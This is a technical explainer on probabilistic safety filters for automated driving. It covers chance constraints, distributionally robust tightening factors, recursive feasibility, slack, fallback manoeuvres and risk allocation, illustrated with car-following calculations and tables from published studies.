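Moving $u$ to the right and squaring gives $0.19u^2 - 8u + 7 = 0$ at the limit. The smaller root is 0.89, and the larger one is an artefact of the squaring. The filter therefore sends +0.89 m/s². Uncertainty in the gain reduces the acceleration by only 0.11 m/s² here, because a 30% error in a gentle acceleration is small.

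### Published computing times

A one-dimensional problem like this one takes microseconds to solve. Realistic filters take milliseconds, depending mainly on how they represent the uncertainty and how far ahead they predict. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) timed several barrier-function filters in simulated encounters with three pedestrians in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. Kim and colleagues timed filters with backup manoeuvres on a simulated five-lane road, and *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* compares robust filters on a car-like vehicle that steers between two obstacles.

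| Method | Source | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Backup manoeuvre, search over switching times in parallel | Kim and colleagues | 3 ms |
| Backup manoeuvre turned into a barrier function | Kim and colleagues | 28 ms |
| Barrier function, no model of uncertainty | Chang and colleagues | 22 ms |
| Barrier function checked against 100 samples | Chang and colleagues | 56–77 ms |
| Distributionally robust barrier function | *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* | 26 ms |
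| Robust backup filter, 50 switching times with 1,000 simulations each | *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* | 20 ms |
| Planner over a whole horizon with a Wasserstein set | *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* | 7.3 s |

All but the last of these times would fit within a 100 ms control step. The times were measured on different computers, and the robust backup filter ran its simulations on a graphics card. They are also averages, but a filter in a car has to meet its deadline even at the slowest step.

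The number of samples can largely determine how long the corrected action takes to compute. Mestres and colleagues estimate that solving the cone program takes time proportional to $\sqrt{NM}\,(m+N)^3$, where $N$ is the number of samples, $M$ the number of constraints and $m$ the number of control inputs. With a general-purpose solver, ten times as many samples would take about 3,000 times as long. The moment-based constraint avoids this growth in solving time.

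Rahaman and colleagues suggest running a robust planner at long intervals if it is too slow, with a small barrier-function filter beneath it to prevent collisions in between. They did not test this arrangement.

### Why the two-second check is short-sighted

In the car-following case, suppose that the ego car holds the permitted +1.0 m/s² for the full two seconds and the lead car keeps its speed. The gap is now 16 m and the ego car is closing at 5 m/s. The same constraint becomes

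$$16 - 2\cdot 5 + 2a_o - 2u \ \ge\ 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le -2 - 3 = -5\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

The lead driver has done nothing unexpected, yet the car has to go from gentle acceleration to hard braking. The result is worse with the uncertain gain. After two seconds at +0.89, the acceleration request must be −19 m/s² to satisfy the cone constraint, which no car can achieve.

In practice the filter recomputes the action every tenth of a second instead of holding it for two seconds. The acceleration limit then falls gradually from +1.0 to about −1 m/s² and the gap settles at 16 m, if the lead car keeps its speed and the gain is exact. Frequent correction therefore hides the problem in ordinary following.

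The problem becomes visible when the speeds differ more. Suppose the car has the same constraint and exact brakes, and approaches stationary traffic at 30 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s². The filter first forbids acceleration when the gap is 76 m. The car could still stop, since it needs 75 m, but the constraint requires only gentle braking at first, and the required braking takes half a second to reach 6 m/s². By then the gap is 61 m and the car needs 68 m, so it hits the queue at about 9 m/s. The filter had found and taken an admissible action at every step until the required braking reached 6 m/s².

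### Recursive feasibility

A filter is *recursively feasible* if applying an admissible action at one step always guarantees that an admissible action will exist at the next. The two-second check lacks this property because it doesn't account for the limit on how hard the car can brake.

The standard remedy is a terminal condition. The filter plans a sequence of actions and requires the last planned state to lie in a *control-invariant* set, meaning a set of states in which some permitted action always keeps the car inside the set. The simplest example is standing still at a safe distance from stationary obstacles. If the filter has a valid plan now, then at the next step it can drop the first action and append one that keeps the car in the terminal set. This gives another valid plan, so the problem still has a solution. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*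 (2018) gives a theorem of this kind for tube-based planning in linear systems with bounded disturbances.

The terminal set can be small. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that planning over the horizon enlarges the region the filter can certify, so the designer does not have to compute that whole region in advance. The amount of computation needed to find it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

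For car following, a natural terminal condition is that the ego car can stop behind the lead car even if the lead brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Suppose the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and the ego car can brake at 6 m/s². At the start of the example, the lead car would come to rest 54.3 m ahead of the ego car's present position, and the ego car needs 52.1 m to stop, so it meets the condition with 2.2 m to spare. To still meet it 0.1 s later, the ego car must brake at 0.8 m/s², whereas the two-second check permitted it to accelerate at 1.0 m/s².

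This condition uses no probabilities, and how restrictive it is depends strongly on the two braking rates. If the ego car could also brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 39 m and the condition would not restrict the next action. The condition also guarantees less than the chance constraint requires, because it only rules out contact and does not enforce the 10 m gap. A filter can use both, with the chance constraint governing ordinary driving and the stopping condition ensuring that full braking can still prevent a collision.

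#### Keeping the last plan

The filter can also store its last valid plan as a fallback. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter first looks for a new plan that starts with the learned action. If it finds none, the system continues along the plan from the previous step, which the filter has already verified and which leads to the terminal safe set.

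#### What probabilities do to the argument

The shifting argument depends on the next state being one the plan allowed for, which a chance constraint does not guarantee. In the car-following case, the lead car may brake harder than 3 m/s² with a probability of up to 10%, and the next problem then starts from a state the plan did not allow for. Over thousands of steps, this is almost certain to happen at least once.

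Uncertain predictions make it harder to find a safe action. In *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that a prediction network applied to a real intersection predicted positions four seconds ahead that varied by up to 28 m. There may be no plan that avoids a region that large.

Ren and colleagues obtain recursive feasibility by assuming that uncertainty about the other car's position at a given future moment shrinks as that moment approaches. They tighten the current constraints to allow for the worst shift in the prediction within stated limits, so that the next step's constraints can't exclude the rest of the current plan. The proof covers manoeuvres with a fixed end, such as a turn or a merge. For open-ended driving, they assume that no constraints from other vehicles apply. Their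 scheme also needs a known family of distributions (mixtures of Gaussians), a requirement that a distributionally robust filter is meant to avoid.

### Detecting that no action exists

A solver's "infeasible" status is unreliable. Chang and colleagues point out that a solver running 20 to 50 times a second often returns it both for a problem that has no solution and for one it did not finish. The filter has to treat both as failures, but a developer reading the log would like to know which one occurred.

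Mestres and colleagues derive tests that take less time than solving the cone program. The idea is easiest to see in the car-following case with an uncertain gain:

$$u + \kappa\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_g^2u^2}\ \le\ b ,$$

where $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the lead car's acceleration and of the gain, and $b$ is the room available (4 at the start). Requesting 1 m/s² more braking lowers the first term by 1. For large requests it raises the second term by $\kappa\sigma_g$. If $\kappa\sigma_g$ is below 1, a hard enough request satisfies the constraint for any $b$. If it is above 1, braking harder eventually adds more uncertainty than room, and there may be no solution. Here $\kappa\sigma_g = 3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$.

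With several control inputs, the same comparison becomes a matrix, and the test uses the sign of its smallest eigenvalue. In the example, the matrix is the single number $0.9^2 - 1 = -0.19$. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, some action satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the test requires checking a further inequality.

Mestres and colleagues apply this test in two directions. Their necessary condition, for risk levels of at most $1/N$, checks the samples one at a time. If none of the samples has a solution for a given constraint, the whole problem has none. A stricter test would need no more computation. At these risk levels the constraint must hold for every sample, so the problem is infeasible if even one sample has no solution.

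The first sufficient condition replaces all the samples with the largest one and works for a single constraint. The second works for any number of constraints but assumes that some controller satisfies the true constraints by a known margin. It checks whether there are enough samples to make the Wasserstein ball small compared with that margin, and its answer is correct with high probability but not with certainty. A problem that fails both conditions may still have a solution.

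The tests were tried on a simulated wheeled robot that started with three samples of its model errors. Whenever the solver failed, the simulation supplied more samples, which shrank the ambiguity ball until an admissible action existed again. The tests never contradicted the solver and took much less time than the solver when there were many samples. Collecting more data is sensible during development but too slow for a car that is closing on a lorry.

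The eigenvalue test also places no limit on the action, so it can be passed even in the state where the car would have to request −19 m/s². A simpler and better test for car following is to evaluate the left side of the constraint at full braking, where it is smallest as long as $\kappa\sigma_g$ is below 1. At −6 m/s² the left side is 0.18, so the car can satisfy the constraint exactly when $b$ is at least 0.18. At the start $b$ is 4, but two seconds later it is −1.7 and the car can no longer satisfy the constraint.

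### Slack variables

A *slack variable* lets the filter break a constraint at a price. In the case with exact brakes, the filter would solve

$$\min_{u,\,s\ge 0}\ (u-1.5)^2 + \lambda_1 s + \lambda_2 s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u \le 1 + s .$$

If the brake limits remain hard constraints, this problem always has a solution, because a large enough $s$ satisfies the relaxed constraint. The penalty on $s$ must have the right form and be large enough to prevent avoidable violations. With only the quadratic term and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the solution is $u = 1.045$, which slightly violates the constraint even though +1.0 was available, because the quadratic penalty is almost zero for small violations. With the linear term and $\lambda_1 \ge 1$, the solution is exactly 1.0.

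Schoellig and colleagues state that, in convex problems, a sufficiently large linear penalty returns the solution of the original problem whenever one exists, and violations occur only when none does. The required penalty weight $\lambda_1$ depends on the size of the correction. If the policy proposes +1.5 and the limit is −6, $\lambda_1$ has to be at least 15. A designer should therefore set it for the largest correction the filter could have to make.

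Using slack weakens the guarantee, but the filter can compute by how much. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² in the state where the cone constraint requires −19 m/s², the slack is 1.9 m/s². The constraint then protects a gap of 6.3 m instead of 10 m at the 10% risk level. Equivalently, the worst-case probability of falling below 10 m rises from 10% to 18.5%. Logging this probability is much more informative to a developer than logging only that the solver used slack.

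*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) uses soft constraints for recovery. Its predictive filter keeps the system safe and also brings it back within the constraints if an unexpected disturbance or a bad starting state puts it outside them.

#### A budget for violations

The risk-budgeted framework of Chang and colleagues asks how much slack a car can use before it leaves the safe region. It starts from the barrier condition $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$, where $h$ is the distance to a pedestrian minus the required 3 m. Let $r_k$ be the smallest value of $\dot h + \alpha h$ during step $k$. If each step lasts $T$ seconds, then

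$$h_{k+1} \ \ge\ \mu h_k + \frac{1-\mu}{\alpha}\,r_k, \qquad \mu = e^{-\alpha T} .$$

A step is good if $r_k$ is at least a chosen margin $\delta$, and bad otherwise. The filter must keep $r_k$ above $-\bar\nu$ even in a bad step. If at most $M$ of the last $W$ steps are bad and $h$ was non-negative when this window began, then $h$ is non-negative at its end whenever

$$\mu^{M}\big(1-\mu^{W-M}\big)\,\delta\ \ge\ \big(1-\mu^{M}\big)\,\bar\nu .$$

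The worst order puts all the bad steps last, because the condition gives recent steps the most weight. With $W = 5$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the permitted violation $\bar\nu$ is 3.8, so four good steps can offset one bad step nearly four times as large. These numbers imply steps of about 0.02 s, so the window lasts about 0.1 s.

A monitor counts the bad steps. Normally the car uses a barrier filter that needs little computation and treats the measured positions as exact. When the count reaches the budget, the car switches to a stricter filter that considers 100 combinations of possible vehicle and pedestrian positions. One version switches only if the solver has also reported failure, and the other as soon as the budget is used up.

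The hardest test consisted of 300 simulated runs with three pedestrians, each with a reported position up to 5 m off in either direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 m from every pedestrian.

| Filter | Success | Mean closest distance | Mean deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m |
| Strict filter only, no slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m |
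| Strict filter only, with slack | 97% | 12.0 m | 4.3 m |
| Switching on solver failure and used-up budget | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m |
| Switching on used-up budget | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m |

The distances and deviations cover only successful runs, which makes the faster filter look better than it is. Switching keeps most of the strict filter's safety and takes less than half its computing time. In a separate comparison of settings, the strict mode was active in only 1 to 3% of steps. With 300 runs, the difference between 94% and 96% could easily be due to chance.

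The certificate probably contributed less to this result than the switching did. It assumes that no window contains more than one bad step, but the monitor reacts only after the budget is used up, and the next step can still be bad. In successful runs, the solver reported failure in about 16% of steps, and these failures tend to cluster. The certificate also relies on $h$, which depends on the pedestrian's true position, while the low-compute filter computes it from a position that may be metres off.

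Chang and colleagues describe the strict filter as a limit on the CVaR of the worst 5% of cases. As printed, it also requires each of the 100 samples to meet the same limit. If every sample meets the limit, so does the average of the worst ones, and the CVaR constraint has no effect. The strict filter is therefore a small version of the scenario approach, without an ambiguity set.

Their low-compute filter also penalises only the square of the slack, so by the argument above it gives up a little safety at every intervention, even when a full correction was possible.

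### Switching to a fallback manoeuvre

When the optimiser finds no admissible action, slack gives the least bad action for the current step. A fallback manoeuvre, such as braking in lane or moving to an empty lane, is a complete plan for ending the danger. Kim and colleagues consider a fallback valid if, from the current state, it reaches a terminal set within a stated time without leaving the safe region, and then keeps the car in that set.

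The designer's choice of fallback manoeuvre also affects ordinary driving. In Kim and colleagues' highway simulation, the car's own lane was clear, another vehicle occupied the adjacent lane, and the fallback was to move to the empty lane beyond it. Model predictive shielding, which tests only one switching time, used the nominal controller 67.5% of the time and otherwise steered for the empty lane, although going straight on was safe. Gatekeeper, which tests many switching times, used the nominal controller throughout. A fallback of braking in lane might have avoided much of the needless steering.

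*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* extends gatekeeper to uncertain distributions with a method called DRS-gatekeeper. At each step, DRS-gatekeeper considers up to 50 possible times for the car to switch from the nominal policy to the fallback. For each switching time, it simulates the nominal policy followed by the fallback 1,000 times with sampled disturbances and counts the failures. It uses the count to compute an upper bound on the failure probability, then selects the latest switching time whose bound is low enough. If none qualifies, it keeps the switching time it certified before, much as the 2018 predictive filter keeps its last plan.

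DRS-gatekeeper's ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\beta$ in which each sample can move by at most $\beta$. The ball in the previous section limits only the average distance over which probability moves. With DRS-gatekeeper's ball, a simulated run counts as a failure if its safety value is at most $L\beta$, where $L$ bounds how strongly that value can react to the disturbances. Unlike the previous section's margin, this one doesn't grow as the risk level shrinks, but the ball contains no emergency stop unless the samples already contain something close to one.

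#### The comparison

The main comparison uses a simulated car-like vehicle with 25 random starting states and two fixed circular obstacles. The vehicle's speed stays between 9 and 20 m/s, so it cannot stop. Its fallback is to slow down, turn away from the nearest obstacle and circle. The nominal policy simply steers towards the goal. The risk level is 10%, and the sampled disturbances differ from the true ones by up to $\beta = 0.1$.

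| Method | Safe runs | Mean time to goal | Steps under fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust barrier filter | 16% | 6.2 s | has none |
| Wasserstein tube planner | 28% | 5.1 s | has none |
| Statistical model predictive shielding | 4% | 9.6 s | 38% |
| Original gatekeeper | 16% | 6.5 s | 3% |
| DRS-gatekeeper | 96% | 7.5 s | 17% |

For the first two methods, the paper counts a run as unsafe if the solver finds no solution, and it does not separate these runs from collisions. Their low scores therefore show that a distributionally robust constraint needs a plan for infeasibility, not that it fails to prevent collisions. In a road car, a solver failure would trigger braking, but this vehicle could not brake to a standstill. The tube planner also had to use a linear approximation of the vehicle.

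The comparison with the original gatekeeper is cleaner because both methods use the same policy and fallback. Accounting for the disturbances raised the number of safe runs from 4 to 24 out of 25 and added one second of travel time. However, the test used stationary obstacles and no learned policy.

Another experiment in the paper shows how a filter can have no admissible answer for purely statistical reasons. At a risk level of 1%, DRS-gatekeeper used the fallback at every step and never reached the goal. With the stated settings, half of the permitted risk goes to the fallback, which leaves about 0.5% for the simulated runs. But even if none of the 1,000 simulations fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.85%, so the filter could not have certified anything, however safe the situation was. It would have needed at least about 1,700 simulations per switching time.

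Keeping the old switching time also gives a weaker guarantee here than in a filter with bounded disturbances. The old certificate limited the risk from an earlier state. If unfavorable disturbances since then have left no new certificate available, the risk from the current state may be well above that limit. The guarantee applies to each certified decision separately, and according to the paper, covering a whole drive would require smaller risk levels and more caution.

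Two larger simulations used fallbacks that were plausible but unverified. In the first, a racing car's fallback was to follow the centre line at 6 m/s. With disturbances taken from recorded driving, the car completed half a lap in 92% of 50 runs with the filter and 76% without it. In the second, an F-16 flying through a canyon stayed safe in 88% of runs with the filter, compared with 40% without it, by climbing out when necessary. Without a verified fallback, the guarantee extends only to the end of the simulated horizon, which was half a second for the racing car.

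## Choosing the risk level

The car-following case used a risk level of 10% without justification. If the designer knows only the mean and covariance, lowering the risk level to 1% reduces the highest permitted acceleration from +1 to almost −6 m/s². Under a Gaussian assumption, the same change reduces the acceleration limit by about 1 m/s². A designer therefore can't sensibly choose a risk level without deciding what to assume about the shape of the distribution.

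### Tightening factors under five assumptions

Let $Z$ be the prediction error in the dangerous direction, measured in standard deviations from its mean. Each assumption about shape gives an upper bound on $P(Z \ge v)$, which leads to a tightening factor in the same way as Cantelli's inequality. For example, a unimodal distribution has a single peak and falls away on both sides of it. Its bound is Cantelli's multiplied by 4/9:

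$$P(Z \ge v)\ \le\ \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v^2}, \qquad v \ge \sqrt{5/3} .$$

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves this bound and those for symmetric, symmetric unimodal and arbitrary distributions. It also gives distributions that meet each bound exactly, so none of the factors can be smaller. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives the Gaussian factor and both unimodal ones for planning a power grid, with the limit of 1/6 on the risk level.

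| Known besides mean and variance | Factor | Valid for | ε = 10% | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ | any ε | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | $\sqrt{2/(9\varepsilon)}$ | ε ≤ 1/6 | 1.49 | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Unimodal | $\sqrt{4/(9\varepsilon)-1}$ | ε ≤ 1/6 | 1.86 | 2.81 | 6.59 |
| Symmetric | $\sqrt{1/(2\varepsilon)}$ | ε ≤ 1/2 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
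| Nothing | $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ | any ε | 3.00 | 4.36 | 9.95 |

In the car-following case, the lead car's acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the acceleration limit is 4 m/s² minus the factor times 1 m/s².

| Risk level | Gaussian | Only mean and covariance known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.72 m/s² | 1.00 m/s² |
| 5% | 2.36 m/s² | −0.36 m/s² |
| 1% | 1.67 m/s² | −5.95 m/s² |

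At 10%, knowing that the distribution is unimodal removes two thirds of the difference between the robust and Gaussian limits. At 1% it removes less than half, because a unimodal distribution can still have a long tail. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the distribution that attains the bound. In the car-following example, the driver accelerates at 0.15 m/s² in 97% of cases. In the other 3%, the acceleration is spread evenly from that value down to −10 m/s², slightly beyond what tyres allow. In one third of those cases, or 1% of the total, the driver brakes harder than 6.59 m/s².

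### Which shape fits traffic

Symmetry is a poor assumption for other cars' speeds, because cars can brake at 8 m/s² but accelerate much more slowly at motorway speed. It is more plausible for a car's sideways position in its lane.

The unimodality assumption fails when a driver chooses between two manoeuvres. Suppose the lead driver brakes at 3 m/s² one time in ten and otherwise accelerates at 0.33 m/s². The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation 1 m/s², but the distribution has two peaks. A filter that uses the unimodal factor for a 5% risk level allows for only 2.81 m/s² of braking, so this driver violates the constraint 10% of the time.

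In Roald and colleagues' power grid, many separate forecast errors add up, so the total is close to Gaussian even when the individual errors are not. A gap on the road usually depends on one driver's decision, so a road filter doesn't benefit from this averaging. Roald and colleagues also note that a distributional assumption such as unimodality has to hold only for the single number in the constraint, whatever the distribution of the quantities behind it, so it can be tested on recorded gaps. Applying the assumption to that number also avoids the infinitely many second-order cone constraints that arise in *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018), which defines unimodality for the whole random vector.

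Without good evidence about the shape, the designer should use the last row of the table of factors.

### The same action with a different claim

A factor of 3 on the standard deviation corresponds to a risk level of 10% when only the mean and covariance are known, and to 0.135% when the distribution is Gaussian. A robust filter at 10% and a Gaussian filter at 0.135% with the same mean and covariance therefore output the same action in every situation. At a robust risk level of 5%, the matching Gaussian level is about 6.5 in a million, and at 1% it is about $10^{-23}$.

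One designer can claim that the action's probability of violation is at most 10% for any distribution with these moments, and the other that it is 0.135% if the errors are Gaussian, but both claims are true of both filters. For a factor of 3, intermediate assumptions give upper bounds of 2.5% for symmetric unimodal errors, 4.4% for unimodal errors and 5.6% for symmetric errors.

At the same risk level, a robust filter keeps a larger margin than a Gaussian filter, so an experiment in which the robust filter is safer has compared a large margin with a small one. Renganathan and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and their robust planner rejected narrow passages that the Gaussian planner accepted. A Gaussian planner with a low enough risk level would have rejected the same passages.

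### Several vehicles and several moments

All the factors so far apply to one inequality. With five vehicles and ten future time steps there are 50, and the designer usually wants to limit the probability that any of them fails. The standard solution, dividing the permitted risk among them, relies on *Boole's inequality*, also called the union bound:

$$P(\text{at least one constraint fails})\ \le\ \sum_{i} P(\text{constraint } i \text{ fails}) .$$

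The risk levels $\varepsilon_i$ of the individual constraints need only add up to at most $\varepsilon$. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states the method in this general form. Nair and colleagues used the simplest version in their dual-control planner, giving every constraint an equal share of $\varepsilon$.

Splitting a 5% risk equally over 50 constraints leaves 0.1% for each. The Gaussian factor then rises from 1.64 to 3.09, which is still practical for a car. The robust factor rises from 4.36 to 31.6, which would require the car in the example to brake at 27.6 m/s². Splitting the risk therefore tightens a robust filter far more than a Gaussian one, so the designer has good reason to avoid equal shares.

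#### Unequal shares

A constraint with plenty of room needs little of the permitted risk. If it has room for $t$ standard deviations of error, its worst-case probability of failure is $1/(1+t^2)$, so its share of the risk need not be larger than that.

Suppose the car-following case also has a car in each neighbouring lane, one with room for 10 standard deviations of sideways error and the other with room for 12. The worst-case probabilities that the error exceeds this room are 0.99% and 0.69%. A total risk of 5% then leaves 3.3% for the lead car, which gives a factor of 5.4 and requires the ego car to brake at 1.4 m/s² or harder. An equal split would leave the lead car 1.7% and require braking at 3.7 m/s² or harder.

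To check the nominal action, the filter doesn't need to allocate anything. It can compute $1/(1+t_i^2)$ for every constraint, add up the results and pass the action if the sum is at most $\varepsilon$. The same expression works for the correction:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1+t_i(u)^2}\ \le\ \varepsilon ,$$

where $t_i(u)$ is the room that action $u$ leaves in constraint $i$. If the standard deviations don't depend on the action, each $t_i$ is linear in $u$. The function $1/(1+t^2)$ is convex for $t$ above 0.58, and every constraint with a share below 75% has more room than that. The best allocation is then part of a convex problem, although no longer a quadratic program.

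Optimising the shares of risk is harder when the uncertainty depends on the plan. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) studies this problem for planners that use feedback to shape the spread of future positions, with one constraint for each combination of time step and half-plane. *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2022) extends the problem to moment-based ambiguity sets.

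#### Shares for different manoeuvres

Risk can also be divided among the things another driver might do. In Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*, a prediction network gives each possible manoeuvre a probability $p_j$ and a Gaussian distribution of positions. If the permitted risk is $\varepsilon_j$ during manoeuvre $j$, the total for the constraint is the weighted sum

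$$\sum_j p_j\,\varepsilon_j\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

Suppose a driver keeps his lane with probability 90% and changes lanes with probability 10%, and the total allowed risk is 2%. The planner can allow a 2% risk in both cases, or 1% if he keeps his lane and 11% if he changes. The second choice lowers the Gaussian factor from 2.05 to 1.23 for the lane change and raises it to 2.33 for lane keeping.

Alternating between choosing these levels and choosing the plan takes a lot of computation, so Nair and colleagues approximate the joint choice with a single cone program. They compared it with fixed levels in simulated traffic, using 50 starting conditions for each manoeuvre. The solver found a plan at 99.9% of steps in unprotected left turns, up from 98.4% with fixed levels, and at 98.8% of steps in lane changes, up from 96.1%. Computing time rose by about a quarter, and the closest distance to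 other vehicles hardly changed.

Reducing planner failures matters because, in the road test, the car switched to braking mildly in its lane whenever the planner found no solution. But most of the improvement over a simple planner came from letting later actions react to the other vehicles. Without those reactions and with fixed risk levels, the solver found a plan at only 81 to 83% of steps. The exact risk level enforced is also unclear, because the stated level was 2% but the published approximation of the Gaussian distribution ends at two standard deviations, or 2.3% risk.

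A distributionally robust filter would also need an ambiguity set that covers errors in $p_j$, because the weighted sum is wrong if the network underestimates the probability of a lane change.

#### Joint formulations

Boole's inequality is exact when no two constraints ever fail together. For 50 independent constraints, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is 4.9%, close to the bound of 5%. If all 50 always fail together, that probability is only 0.1%.

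A joint method can improve on the sum of the individual risk bounds only if the designer knows something about how the errors are related. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of each constraint separately, the ambiguity set includes a distribution in which every constraint fails as often as Cantelli's inequality allows and no two failures coincide.

In driving, how the constraints depend on each other is often known. If the prediction module assumes that each vehicle holds one unknown acceleration over the horizon, that acceleration determines whether the vehicle's ten constraints, one per time step, hold. All ten hold exactly when the tightest one does, so the 50 constraints for five vehicles reduce to five. Each can then have a risk level of 1% instead of 0.1%, which lowers the factor on the standard deviation from 31.6 to 9.95.

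Another joint method draws an ellipsoid that contains the random vector with the required probability and keeps the whole ellipsoid inside the safe region. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) reports that this is generally more conservative than Boole's inequality. For 50 independent Gaussian errors and a total risk of 5%, the ellipsoid extends 8.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.09 when the risk is divided equally under Boole's inequality. The scenario approach does not require dividing the total risk among the constraints.

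### From one decision to one hour

A passenger would rather know the risk per hour than per decision. At ten decisions a second, the filter makes 36,000 decisions an hour. By Boole's inequality, keeping the probability of any violation in an hour below 0.0001 requires

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.0001}{36{,}000} \approx 3\cdot 10^{-9}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) \approx 19{,}000 .$$

The filter in the example would have to allow for a lead car that brakes at 19,000 m/s². The Gaussian factor would be only 5.8, but nobody has enough data to confirm that real drivers follow a Gaussian distribution that far from the mean.

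An hourly bound of 0.0001 allows one violation in 10,000 hours, which is not especially strict. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted about 6.1 million police-reported crashes in 2023, in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At an average of 30 mph, that is one crash in about 18,000 hours. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in about 2.8 million hours at the same speed. Matching the death rate in the same way would take a factor of more than 300,000. These averages cover all roads and drivers, and they omit many unreported minor crashes.

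The calculation greatly overstates the risk. Consecutive decisions cover almost the same two seconds, so one hard braking manoeuvre can count as twenty violations. An hour contains only 1,800 separate two-second periods, although using this number would still give a factor of about 4,200. The calculation also assumes that the car is at the edge of the permitted region at every step. Much of the time, no other vehicle can reach the car within the horizon, so the true risk from the constraint is zero.

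Real drivers are also much less dangerous than the worst-case distribution. The lead driver would have to brake violently about every 200 seconds to reach a risk level of 1% in every two-second period. Roald and colleagues expect robust constraints to fail less often than $\varepsilon$ in practice. In the parking simulation by Wang and colleagues, the risk limits for the separate steps add up to at least 100%, but only 2.9% of runs had a collision.

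The best way to avoid absurdly large margins is to use the physical limit on braking. If the lead car can't brake harder than 8 m/s², the filter never has to allow for more than that. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the robust margin reaches 8 m/s² at a risk level of $1/(1+8^2)$, or 1.5%. Below this level the filter enforces the worst-case constraint, which holds with certainty if the limit is right. Lowering $\varepsilon$ further doesn't change the constraint, so a designer who wants a very small hourly risk from the two-second constraint has to rely on physical limits.

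### What a violation means

In the example, a violation means only that the gap falls below 10 m. If the following car accelerates at the permitted 1 m/s² while the lead car brakes at 3.5 m/s², a gap of 9 m remains.

The filter also reacts before the two seconds are over. Suppose the lead car brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², while the ego car keeps accelerating for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The ego car stops 5.6 m behind the lead car, violating the gap constraint without colliding. If the lead car braked harder or the ego car reacted later, they could collide. The probability that a violation becomes a collision depends on the perception delay, the brakes and the fallback manoeuvre, none of which appear in $\varepsilon$.

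The actual frequency of violations can be far below the chosen risk level, even when the planner knows the distribution exactly. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) simulates two vehicles approaching a crossing at 20 km/h from 15 m away, where the human driver could brake or drive through. The planner, which knew the distribution, limited the total probability of coming too close over six seconds to 10%, but the actual probability was 2.9%. It enforced the limit using Boole's inequality and a smooth function that overestimates each violation.

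Börve and colleagues also tested planners that are given less information. The worst-case planner guards against every decision the driver might make. The robust planners estimate the probabilities of those decisions from samples and allow for error in the estimates.

| Planner | Automated vehicle crosses first | Violations | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.7% | 0% | 189 |
| Robust, 1,000 samples | 50.0% | about 0% | 45 |
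| Robust, 1 million samples | 50.3% | 0.1% | 31 |
| Robust, 1 billion samples | 55.9% | 1.2% | 24 |
| Known distribution | 58.8% | 2.9% | 19 |

With only 1,000 samples, allowing a small risk removed most of the worst-case planner's performance penalty and led to almost no violations. Further gains required unrealistic amounts of data. The study used one scene, and it computed each plan once, so the differences would probably be smaller for a car that replans.

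For a driving filter, $\varepsilon$ is therefore best understood as a setting for how much braking the car prepares for in advance. If $b$ is that braking, measured from the mean prediction, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+b^2} .$$

In the example, a risk level of 10% means preparing for 3 m/s², 5% for 4.4 m/s² and 2% for 7 m/s². The designer can discuss these values with a test driver. The robust guarantee holds for each decision, but the designer has to measure the crash rate through testing.

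### A procedure for choosing ε

1. Fix the covariance first. An error in $\sigma$ changes the margin just as a different risk level would, and tuning both together hides which one is wrong.
2. Find the lowest useful level by putting the hardest physically possible braking into the formula for $\varepsilon$. If even that level seems too risky, use the worst-case constraint.
3. Choose how much braking the car should prepare for in advance, and convert it into a risk level. Milder braking should never surprise the car, while harder braking is left to replanning and the stopping condition.
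4. Adopt a smaller factor from the table only if recordings support the assumed shape, including in rare situations such as emergency stops.
5. Decide whether the level applies to each constraint or to all of them together. For a joint limit, leave out vehicles that can't reach the car within the horizon, merge time steps that depend on the same random number and add up the worst-case probabilities of the rest.
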